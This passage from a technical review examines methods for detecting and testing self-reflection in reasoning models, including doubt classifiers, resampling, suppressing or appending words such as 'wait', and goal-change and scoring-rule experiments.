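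The doubt classifier's test was larger, but easier than classifying sentences in real traces. GPT wrote the 200 doubtful sentences as variations on ten real ones, and the researchers picked the other 200 from traces after filtering out any that expressed doubt. The classifier caught 99.5% of the doubtful sentences and wrongly flagged 12% of the others.

In undisturbed traces it flags 15.3% of sentences. Suppose the same error rates apply there, and let d be the true share of doubtful sentences:

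$$0.995\,d + 0.12\,(1 - d) = 0.153$$

This gives d ≈ 0.04, so about three in four flags would be wrong. The real error rate is probably lower than 12%, since the classifier flagged only 6.8% of sentences in traces that another model had paraphrased. Still, even with a kappa of 0.87 on a balanced test, many of the classifier's flags can be wrong when most sentences express no doubt.

### Extracting candidate answers

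Kang and colleagues divide a trace by its candidate answers rather than by marker words. A language model reads the problem and the numbered lines of the trace, then lists every line that states a candidate answer, right or wrong. The model may complete a trivial last step. For example, if the problem asks for the last three digits of a number and the line gives 7000456, it records 456. A program then compares each candidate with the known answer and labels the text between two candidates as confirmatory or corrective, depending on whether and how the answer changed.

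This makes "corrective" a matter of fact, at least for problems with short, checkable answers. But it doesn't cover anything before the first candidate, so it misses line 2 here and would also miss the backtrack in the earlier square-root trace.

Four people checked 426 candidates extracted from 100 traces. They judged 94% to be real candidate answers, and also 94% to be in the right form. They saw only what the extractor had found, so the test doesn't measure how many candidates the extractor missed. If a model first answers 5, then corrects itself to 7, and the extractor misses the 5, the model appears to have been right the first time. Two extractor models, each run with two sets of instructions, placed the first candidate at similar points in the traces. This is somewhat reassuring, though all four versions could miss the same kind of line.

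The extractor is also instructed to record every restatement of an answer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, corrects it, and then repeats the right one seven times. The extractor would record nine candidates and eight stretches of reflection, only one of them corrective, even though the model fixed its only error. Nine is a realistic number, since Mistral's Magistral-Small averages 9.3 candidates per trace on MATH-500. The finding that over 90% of reflections are confirmatory therefore depends partly on how the extractor counts repetition. Comparing the first candidate with the final answer, as Kang and colleagues also do, avoids this problem.

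### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Resampling finds the sentences that affect the outcome, whatever words they use. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do it as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the chosen sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Keep only the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original.
3. Let the model continue another 100 times with the original sentence in place.
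4. Compare the final answers of the two groups.

If P(a) is the share of continuations without the sentence that end in answer a, and Q(a) is the share with it, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

A sentence's importance is zero when it makes no difference to the model's answers. Suppose the model gets the right answer 40% of the time without the sentence and 90% with it, and there is only one possible wrong answer. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

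In one of their traces, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts towards 20, since the number has five digits and each takes up to four bits. In sentence 13 it begins converting the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows that the chance of a correct answer jumps at that sentence. An older way of measuring a sentence's importance is to stop the model there and make it answer. This misses the jump because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

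The method takes a lot of compute. An average trace has 144 sentences, so scoring all of them takes over 14,000 continuations, and the main analysis covers only 20 traces from ten problems. The method also requires a model that will continue from edited text, which rules out most closed models. Where the model nearly always writes a similar sentence, few continuations remain after step 2 and the estimate becomes unreliable.

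Importance scores also don't identify reconsideration. A plan, a check or a useful formula could also score high, so Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight kinds, which brings back the problems of using a judge. A real change of method can also score near zero. In line 2 of the invented trace, for example, the model could have finished completing the square and still got 7.

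### How often does DeepSeek-R1 change course?

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report two very different rates of shifts for DeepSeek-R1 on the MATH-500 problems. Their main table shows shifts in 4.96% of traces. Their main text puts the rate between 0.00% and 0.25%, depending on the temperature (the setting for how randomly each token is drawn), but the appendix table it cites has rates of 4.70% to 5.17%.

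The paper doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the tables were updated and an old sentence was left in the text. The two tables agree. At the four temperatures in the main table, the appendix table lists 793 shifts in 16,000 traces, which is 4.96%. The appendix commentary also describes R1's results on a sliding-block puzzle as not yet available, although the table lists them. The figure to use is therefore about 5%.

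Even so, the 5% figure may not reflect how R1 behaves in ordinary use. The mathematics prompt limits the output to 750 tokens, and the judge received at most 4,096 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 tokens. On the same problems, the later version of R1 that Kang and colleagues tested took 2,241 tokens on average to reach its first candidate answer, so a judge that reads so little would miss most of a trace of normal length. The later version was also right 98% of the time, while R1 under the shorter limit was right in 54% of the traces without a shift.

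Changing the definition changes the rate just as much. In one comparison on a small Qwen model's mathematics traces, 1.2% contained a listed phrase and 0.30% contained a shift according to the judge. Only 0.08% met a formal definition of an "aha moment", which also requires that the model mostly failed the problem earlier in training and now does better in the traces with a shift. Since that definition includes the improvement, it can't be used to find out whether shifts help. (Elsewhere the paper gives the judge's rate for the same model and temperature as 2.17%, again without explaining the difference.)

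It also matters whether the behaviour is counted per sentence or per trace. If the doubt classifier flags 15.3% of sentences, a trace of 144 sentences will contain about 22 flagged ones. A model could therefore express doubt in nearly every trace but change course in only one out of twenty.

### A short protocol

These problems are manageable if the researcher deals with them before running any of the later tests.

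1. **Fix the definition in advance.** Write down the act, whether it needs a marker word, and whether the unit is a sentence, a trace or a pair of candidate answers. "After its first candidate answer, the model substitutes that answer into the original equation" is specific enough to label. "The model reflects" isn't.
2. **Validate the detector on a human-labelled sample.** At least two people should label traces from the same model and kind of problem, without knowing which ones the detector flagged. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of traces, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten examples, so it helps to add extra flagged traces and weight the results to allow for this. Report the missed cases and the wrong flags separately, as well as kappa.
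3. **Use two detectors that fail in different ways.** A judge that needs no marker word and an extractor of candidate answers make a reasonable pair. People should then read the traces on which they disagree.
4. **Record a baseline rate in undisturbed traces.** Use the same model, problems, detector and length limit as in the experiment. If 20% of sentences express doubt after someone inserts an error, that looks like a strong reaction until one knows that the same classifier flags 15.3% when nobody has touched the trace.

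## Removing or adding words such as "wait" and "hmm"

The easiest way to test a phrase's effect is to stop the model from writing it. If accuracy holds up without "wait", the word contributed little to it. Whether the checking helped is a separate question, though people often confuse the two.

### How suppression works

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, where z_i is the score of token i:

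$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To suppress a token, the researcher replaces its score with a very large negative number just before this step. Its probability drops to practically zero, and the probabilities of all the other tokens rise in proportion so that the total is still one.

Suppose a model has just reached an answer, and its next word would be "Wait" with probability 60%, "Hold" (as in "hold on") with 20% and "So" with 20%. If a researcher blocks "Wait", the other two rise to 50% each. If only "Wait" and "Hold on" lead to a check, blocking "Wait" lowers the chance of a check from 80% to 50%. This invented example explains much of what follows.

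A word usually has several tokens in the vocabulary, such as "wait", "Wait", "WAIT" and the versions of each that begin with a space, so the researcher has to find them all.

### NoWait

The best-known experiment of this kind is NoWait, from Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, 32 times on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 hard competition problems, and picked out frequent words from the traces. They report choosing 15 words, but their printed list has 17. Five express hesitation ("wait", "hmm", "oh", "ah" and "maybe") and three refer to checking ("check", "double-check" and "verify"). The rest are "but", "however", "again", "now", "any", "other", "another", "alternative" and "alternatively".

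For each model, they then collected every vocabulary entry that contains one of these words and removed false matches, such as "Ohio" for "oh", by hand. The list is broader than the method's name suggests, since it includes words like "now" and "any" that appear in every kind of text.

Wang and colleagues ran each benchmark five times, limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens, and counted any attempt that ran out of tokens as wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after suppression. AMC 2023 is an easier mathematics competition with 40 problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of very hard science questions.

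| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 69.2 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 | 59.6 → 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 | 57.1 → 51.7 |
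| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 | 53.5 → 76.3 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 | 54.1 → 42.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 | 49.1 → 40.9 |

Without the 17 words, QwQ-32B used 16% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and 31% fewer on AIME 2025, at almost the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tried NoThink, a prompt that tells the model it has already finished thinking, which cut accuracy to 46.7% on AIME 2024 and 40.0% on AIME 2025. So QwQ-32B relies heavily on its written working but doesn't seem to need the 17 words, at least in mathematics.

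### What five runs of 30 problems can show

Thirty problems times five runs is 150 attempts. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B's score went from 110 right to 107, and on AIME 2025 from 100 to 102. If each attempt were an independent draw with success rate p, the standard error of a score over n attempts would be:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.733 \times 0.267}{150}} \approx 0.036$$

That is 3.6 percentage points for one score and about 5.2 for the difference between two. A change of two points is therefore well within noise. But the 95% interval around it runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 8, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss. (The interval is probably somewhat too wide for these particular 30 problems, since a model solves some of them nearly every time and others almost never. For competition problems in general, 30 is a small sample however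 often one repeats it.)

The number of runs also seems to vary. Five runs of 40 problems can only give multiples of half a percentage point, but QwQ-32B's original score on AMC 2023 is 91.25%. Qwen3-32B's 64.44% on AIME 2025 is 58 out of 90, which looks like three runs of 30 problems.

Accuracy can also stay stable because two effects cancel out. QwQ-32B averaged 15,240 tokens on AIME 2025, so some of its attempts may have hit the token limit. Suppressing words such as "wait" could lose a few correct answers by preventing useful checks and gain a few by letting more attempts finish.

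### Where accuracy fell

Accuracy fell more consistently on problems with images. Wang and colleagues tested two vision models on four benchmarks, and accuracy dropped in all eight cases. If suppression had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would drop about once in 256 tries. That figure assumes the results are independent, but two of the benchmarks are versions of the same test. Most of the drops were small, from 0.1 to 2.6 points. The largest were on EMMA-mini, which tests reasoning that needs both the text and the picture. QvQ-72B-Preview fell from 32% to 28%, and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking fell from 34.75% to 27.5% while using 60% fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that NoWait shortens traces by up to 51% "without compromising model utility", but the 51% comes from Kimi-VL, which lost accuracy on all four image benchmarks.

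Results on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond were similar. Five of the six models in the table, including Qwen3-32B, lost between about 5 and 11 points. The sixth, Qwen3-4B, is listed as gaining 23 points and overtaking Qwen3-32B, a model eight times its size. This is probably an error in the table rather than a real gain.

In mathematics, the clearest losses were among the smaller Qwen3 models on AIME 2025, where the 14B, 8B and 4B models lost 16.7, 14.6 and 13.3 points. The standard error is a little over 5 points, so these losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on "wait" because they learned to reason by copying traces full of it, while models trained by reinforcement learning can do without it.

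The comparison can't support that conclusion, because size and training method change together. The Qwen3 model that they class as trained by reinforcement learning has 32 billion parameters, and all the distilled ones have 14 billion or fewer. A bigger model might perform better because it can phrase things in more ways. The classification by training method is also rather unclear, since Kou and colleagues list QwQ-32B, one of the supposed reinforcement learning models, among those fine-tuned on reasoning traces.

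Qwen3-32B's baseline on AIME 2025 also looks oddly low. Without suppression, it scored 66.7%, below the 4B model's 70.0%, although it had the best score of the four models on AIME 2024. With suppression, the models rank by size, scoring 64.4%, 61.3%, 60.0% and 56.7% from largest to smallest. If the 32B model's true baseline were near 80%, as on AIME 2024, it would have lost about as much as the others.

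### Suppressing only the hesitant "wait"

A comparison between models of the same size would help, and one exists for a milder intervention. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove only confirmatory reflections. They had a language model label the reflections in 500 traces as confirmatory or not (its labels matched human labels about 81% of the time), then looked at the probability of each reflection's first word. On average, "wait" had a lower probability when it opened a confirmatory reflection than when it opened another kind. The two distributions overlap, but a threshold partly separates them.

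Their method blocks "wait" only where the model gives it a probability below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, it blocks a "wait" with a probability of 0.2 but keeps one with a probability of 0.6. At 0.9, it blocks nearly all of them. The table shows the changes in average accuracy (in percentage points) and average length over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy at 0.3 | Length at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.9 | Length at 0.9 |
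|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.3 | −6.5% | −0.7 | −18.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.5 | −4.7% | −1.1 | −17.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +0.7 | −0.6% | −1.0 | −12.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.0 | −2.6% | −1.0 | −9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −2.7% | −0.6 | −8.4% |

Removing the hesitant words barely lowers scores, but it doesn't save much either. Removing nearly all of the words lowers each of the five models' scores by about a point. The savings that Liu and colleagues emphasise use a threshold of 0.7 for three models and 0.9 for the other two. They apparently chose these thresholds after seeing the scores, so the savings are probably slightly overstated.

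On AIME 2024, at the 0.9 threshold, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters lost 4.1 points, while QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which are the same size, lost 1.6 each. The two smaller distilled models lost 3.4 and 3.7. This hints that training method, rather than size, explains the difference, but the evidence is weak because each score is based on 240 attempts and the standard error of a difference is about 4 points.

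A "wait" that the model was almost sure to write is more likely to be useful than one it could easily have left out. This is roughly what one would expect if the word were part of a routine triggered by decent but imperfect cues, and it would be surprising if the word were just filler.

### A study in which the words seem crucial

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues in the same month. At each token of a trace, Qian's team estimated the mutual information between the model's internal state and its internal representation of the correct answer, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Most tokens had low and steady values, but a few had much higher ones. The team counted a token as a peak if its value exceeded the upper quartile of the trace by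 more than 1.5 times the interquartile range.

Peaks made up between 0.5% and 5% of the tokens, depending on the model. When Qian and colleagues translated the internal states at the peaks back into words, they often got "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". They then blocked these "thinking tokens" during generation, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell substantially. Blocking the same number of other tokens at random made little difference.

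The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the lists of removed words differ. NoWait keeps "so" and "therefore", which Qian and colleagues removed. *Oops, Wait* found that those two words tend to accompany correct reasoning, while "wait" and "alternatively" often accompany incorrect reasoning. This is a correlation, but it makes it plausible that most of the performance loss Qian and colleagues saw came from removing the words a model uses to draw conclusions.

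The comparison with blocking random tokens is also weak. If those tokens came from the whole vocabulary, the model would not have written most of them in a mathematics problem anyway, so blocking them would hardly affect its output. A fair control would block words that the model uses as often as "wait" and "hmm".

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, ran that control on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They suppressed about 30 words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and even "I" and "we", either by blocking the tokens or by asking the model in the prompt to avoid them. In all 16 comparisons (two models, two methods and four benchmarks), suppressing other words of similar frequency gave lower accuracy than suppressing the reflection words, though often by less than a point.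 On AIME 2024, the 7B model scored 23.4% without the reflection words and 20.5% without the equally common ones. The models seem, if anything, to depend less on the reflection words than on ordinary vocabulary.

Yu and colleagues' results are mixed when compared with no suppression. Blocking the tokens raised the 7B model's score on three benchmarks but lowered it on grade-school mathematics, from 91.2% to 89.5%. The 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 15.1% to 10.1%. The gains call for some caution because Yu and colleagues stopped every attempt at 4,096 tokens. The same 7B model averaged 7,755 tokens on AIME 2024 in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the limit must have cut off many attempts, and anything that shortened the traces would have helped.

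The unmodified 7B model scored 21.6% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 in Yu and colleagues' study, 34.7% in Wang and colleagues' and 50.8% in Liu and colleagues'. Differences in setup, such as token limits and prompt templates, moved the score by up to 29 points, far more than any suppression did, so only comparisons within one study mean much.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) gives some evidence against the claim that small distilled models can't manage without "wait". Penalising eight words, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "okay", in the 1.5B distilled model hardly changed its accuracy at any of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, and it shortened each response by about 1,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues' distilled models also lost little accuracy on the easier AMC problems. The losses seem to occur on hard problems, whatever the size of the model.

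### Training a model to use fewer of the words

Blocking tokens pushes a model off the kind of text it learned to write, so some of the damage may come from the disruption. Another option is to train the model to do without. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* does this by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r = C\,\bigl(1 - \alpha_1 f(R) - \alpha_2 f(L)\bigr)$$

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, R is the number of reflection tokens and L is the length of the response. The function f turns each count into a number between 0 and 1, depending on how it compares with the model's other correct attempts at the same problem. The two weights add up to 0.2. A right answer with an unusual number of "wait"s therefore still earns most of the reward, but slightly less than a right answer with few.

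With both penalties, the 1.5B distilled model's responses became 53.1% shorter and its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 5.8 points. The penalty on reflection words alone shortened responses by 29.6% and raised accuracy by 5.6 points. The length penalty alone shortened them by 58.1% but raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. Some of the improvement probably comes from the extra training itself, but discouraging the words evidently did no harm.

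The penalty may have discouraged checking less than it appears, though, because it counts only words from a list. A model that learns to check its answer using words not on the list avoids the penalty and still benefits from checking.

Kou and colleagues found that in the runs where reinforcement learning raised accuracy without "wait", none of the other openers they counted, such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", took its place. Other models use different words when they reconsider. For example, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia fine-tuned on reasoning traces, opens many sentences with "but" and "perhaps" and rarely writes "wait".

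### Adding "Wait"

The reverse experiment adds the word. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues popularized it in early 2025 with *s1*, for which they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces. When the model is about to end its chain of thought, their method, budget forcing, blocks the end marker, appends "Wait", and lets the model continue. On AIME 2024 this raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17.

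Later work was less encouraging. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (Ghosal et al., 2025) reported that forcing models to think longer raises accuracy at first and then lowers it. *It's Not That Simple* (Wu, 2025) found that a model repeatedly given "Wait" may alternate between solutions. A model that was searching for the answer would presumably settle once it found one, unless it took "Wait" as a sign that something was wrong.

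Qian and colleagues tried a variant that appends one of their thinking tokens, such as "So" or "Hmm", whenever some of the token budget remains. On grade-school problems, accuracy kept rising past 1,024 tokens, where the unmodified model levelled off. On AIME 2024, the method did slightly worse than the unmodified model at some intermediate budgets and did better only beyond 6,144 tokens. Like budget forcing, this method gives the model both a cue and more tokens to work with. Appending neutral text of the same length would show how much the cue adds.

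Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gives the best evidence that the word itself does something. The benchmark presents the same mistake in two ways. In one version the user's message contains it, for instance "the answer is 3" after the question of what 1 + 1 is. In the other, the experimenter writes the mistake into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. Only the supposed speaker differs. Tsui defines the blind spot as

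$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's own text})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}$$

so a model that fixes 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 0.75.

Fourteen models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. They could recognise these mistakes, since they corrected them in the user's text, but they left most of them uncorrected in their own. When Tsui appended "Wait" after the mistake, with no further training, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off went from 4.5% correct to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with reasoning mode on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait".

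The training data probably explains this. Tsui counted words like "wait", "however" and "hold on" in fine-tuning datasets. The median example in ordinary instruction data contained none, because people write and prefer polished answers. In two datasets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and fine-tuning an ordinary model on 5,306 such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

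These models can evidently check a sum, but they usually don't check their own until something prompts them to. Here the experimenter added "Wait" and a real correction followed, so the word can help cause a correction even where it isn't necessary for one. But every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the benchmark can't show what an added "Wait" does to text that was already right, which is where search and a cue-triggered routine should give different results. The size of the effect also depends on the planted errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them to the same models as a user's mistakes, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

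### The word and the check

Wang and colleagues show two traces of Qwen3-32B solving for x + y, where x and y are positive numbers satisfying y³ = x² and (y − x)² = 4y². In the ordinary trace, the model finds x = 27 and y = 9, writes "Wait, let me check if this satisfies both equations", and substitutes the numbers. With the 17 words suppressed, it finds the same numbers, writes "Hold on, before finalizing answer, let me confirm", and makes the same substitutions, 9³ = 27² = 729 and (−18)² = 4 × 81 = 324.

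In the suppressed trace, the model still writes "BUT hold on" and solves the problem a second time under the heading "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH". Both "but" and "alternative" were banned, but the capitalised versions presumably got through because the vocabulary splits them into pieces that don't contain the whole word. "Checking" also got through. In another example, a vision model under suppression wrote the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish "otros" in the middle of English sentences. The filter had removed the English words, and the model used the closest words still available.

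If a model stays accurate when a word such as "wait" is suppressed, it doesn't need the word. It may still need to check its work, which it went on doing without the word. Wang and colleagues write in their discussion that NoWait cuts unnecessary self-reflection but leaves self-reflection possible. Their abstract is less precise, saying that the method "disables explicit self-reflection". Yu and colleagues also found that models still verify their work without the markers.

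Sometimes whether a model checks its work does depend on the word. Liu and colleagues show a trace in which a model counts the ways to arrange 3 mathematics books and 5 English books on a shelf so that each subject stays together. They went back to two places where the model had written "Wait" and let it continue four times from each. At one place, all four continuations double-checked, in varying words. At the other, one began with "Wait" and returned to an earlier approach, while three stated the result as 6 × 6 × 120 = 4,320. The correct answer is 2 × 6 × 120 = 1,440, because the two blocks of books can stand in only two orders. Rechecking would have been useful here, and whether the model did it depended on which first word was sampled.

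The vision model's trace with the foreign words is a more worrying example. The question was how the energy of a pendulum changes when someone adds an item to it, ignoring friction. The ordinary trace is 2,119 tokens long and wavers a good deal before settling on conservation of energy. The suppressed trace is 445 tokens long. It describes the whole video, then gives the same answer without any physics. Wang and colleagues call this more straightforward, but suppression removed the reasoning along with the hesitation, which may partly explain why accuracy fell on the image benchmarks.

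The Qwen3-32B trace is evidence against one of the three hypotheses, bare verbal habit, at least for that check. If the substitution still appears with a different opening when its usual one is blocked, it doesn't depend on a particular phrase. But this doesn't favour search over a cue-triggered routine, because the cue might be an answer the model has just reached, which could lead to "hold on" as easily as to "wait".

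To test the effect of checking itself, a researcher would have to remove the checks, however they are worded. A judge could read each new sentence and discard any that tests an earlier result, and the model could then try again, with filler added to keep the length the same. Kang and colleagues have come closest so far, by measuring the small gain in accuracy from the text after the first candidate answer. Their measurement covers every check of a finished answer, in any wording, but not the checks the model makes before reaching its first answer.

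## Changing the goal while the problem stays the same

A check that still appears when its usual opening word is blocked could be either search or a routine. Changing the goal distinguishes the two better. In this counterpart to outcome devaluation in rats, the experimenter keeps the materials fixed, changes only what counts as success, and sees whether the intermediate steps change to suit. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) explains the logic for people: when the goal changes, different features of the same situation become relevant.

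### An example with four numbers

For example, a model could play a round of Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used, with the numbers 4, 6, 7 and 25 and a target of 31. In this version the model may leave numbers out, so the easiest solution is 25 + 6. The experimenter then changes the target to 32, which is 25 + 7. In half of the traces, the change comes before the reasoning starts. In the rest, it comes in a message inserted into the trace just after the model has written "25 + 6 = 31".

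| | New target before the reasoning starts | New target after the model has found 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | "32 − 25 is 7, and I have a 7" | "31 is one short, so swap the 6 for the 7", then a check against 32 |
| Cue-triggered routine | Much the same, if the routine is to subtract the largest number from the target | "Let me check: 25 + 6 = 31, correct", as after any finished sum |
| Bare verbal habit | "Wait" and "let me check" in the usual places, with no comparison to 32 | "Wait, let me double-check", then nothing that depends on either target |

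Changing the target early is a weak test because the target is itself a cue, and a decent routine can work with any target number. Changing it late is harder for a routine to handle, since a finished sum normally triggers a confirmatory check.

A more unusual goal would be an even harder test. Suppose the model has to reach a whole-number total as close to 31 as possible but not equal to it. The prompt still contains 31, but now 25 + 7 is right and 25 + 6 is wrong. A model that checks out of habit would accept 25 + 6 because it matches the number in the prompt, while a model that searches should reject it for the same reason.

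The researcher should count final answers separately from steps. In the steps, the researcher should count the checks that compare a result with 32, the checks that compare one with 31, the subgoals that make sense only for 32 (such as finding a 7), and the lines before the first such subgoal. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) makes a similar separation for customer-service agents, timing their first acknowledgement of a changed goal, their first relevant action and their eventual success. Acknowledgement alone doesn't show that the later steps have changed, since a model can write "the target is now 32" and carry on as before.

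Existing instructions for a language-model judge cover part of the labeling. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) counts how often a model checks its work against the target, backtracks, or sets a subgoal. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) also counts steps that work backwards from the target. For a goal-change test, the judge must also label which target each step serves.

A program should also check the arithmetic in the trace, because a model can write the target after the equals sign even when the sum is wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a Countdown trace where the model, given a target of 406, writes 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406, though the left side equals 504. If the new target is 32, a judge that looks only for "32" could mistake the false sum "25 + 6 = 32" for a change of plan.

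### Making the comparison fair

Any interruption might make a model reconsider, and a model trying out combinations will sometimes write 25 + 7 anyway. So a control group should get a message of the same length saying that the target is still 31. The measure of goal sensitivity is then a difference:

$$P(\text{step serves 32} \mid \text{target changed}) - P(\text{step serves 32} \mid \text{target repeated})$$

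If the next subgoal serves the new target, 32, in 70 of 100 traces after the change and in 10 of 100 traces when the target is repeated instead, the sensitivity is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

The model must also be able to reach the new target. If it can't find 32 in a fresh conversation, its failure after a late change isn't evidence about its goals. It must also have accepted the change, unlike the people who kept pressing keys for a snack they still wanted. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) separates three kinds of failure with conflicting instructions. The trace may leave out or misstate an instruction, it may work out the wrong priority, or it may get the instructions and their priority right but the final response ignores them. A check against 31, the old target, is much better evidence of habit when the trace has already stated the new target correctly.

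The wording of the prompts also has to match, because it can affect the response more than the goal does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints of small open models on factual questions under a rule that made answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) had proposed stating such thresholds in prompts. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstentions by 0.8 percentage points. An experimenter who changed both at once could have credited the goal with a large rise in abstentions that came almost entirely from the format.

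### Changing the price of a mistake

Scoring rules make a convenient goal change because the question can stay the same to the letter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, and varied λ from 0.1 to 100. A model that is right with probability c gains by answering only if

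$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

so it should be 50% sure when the penalty is 1, 91% sure when it is 10 and 99% sure when it is 100. The models hardly changed what they did. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode made the choice that its own stated confidence called for only 12% of the time once the penalty reached 10. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

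Moon tested whether the models ignored the threshold because they lacked a usable sense of their own confidence. The test showed each model its own answer together with the probability that it was correct. On a scale where obeying the threshold scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, so they could apply the rule to some extent. But when they had to decide about their own answers without help, they mostly didn't apply it, since raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

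In other studies, models did respond to the changed goal, though imperfectly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have. *I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini responded to the reward for abstaining but not to the penalty for a wrong answer. Raising the reward from 0.4 to 40 points cut the share of its answers that were wrong from 42% to 29%, while raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left that share at about 42%. Under the higher penalty, it should have answered only when more than 99% sure. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, it should never have answered. The model seems to react to the mention of a large reward for abstaining without working out what the payoffs imply.

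All four studies score only the model's decision whether to answer. A reasoning model could in principle check its work more carefully when mistakes have worse consequences, but these figures would not show it.

### Old solutions to altered problems

Other studies edit a familiar problem so that the familiar solution no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents two edited versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. The original method still works on the easy edit but not on the hard one. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the originals, 95% on the easy edits and 78% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67%, 62% and 39%, respectively.

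Most of these edits change the problem as well as the goal, and the hard versions need more advanced mathematics, so part of the drop is due to ordinary difficulty. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems where it had solved an easier version, and attributed 8 of them (40%) to memorisation.

One of their examples is close to a pure change of goal. Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are picked at random to give presentations. The original question asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The altered one asks for the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then be in the middle, so the answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. But it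 solved the problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind, so the old solution influences the model's answers but doesn't always determine them.

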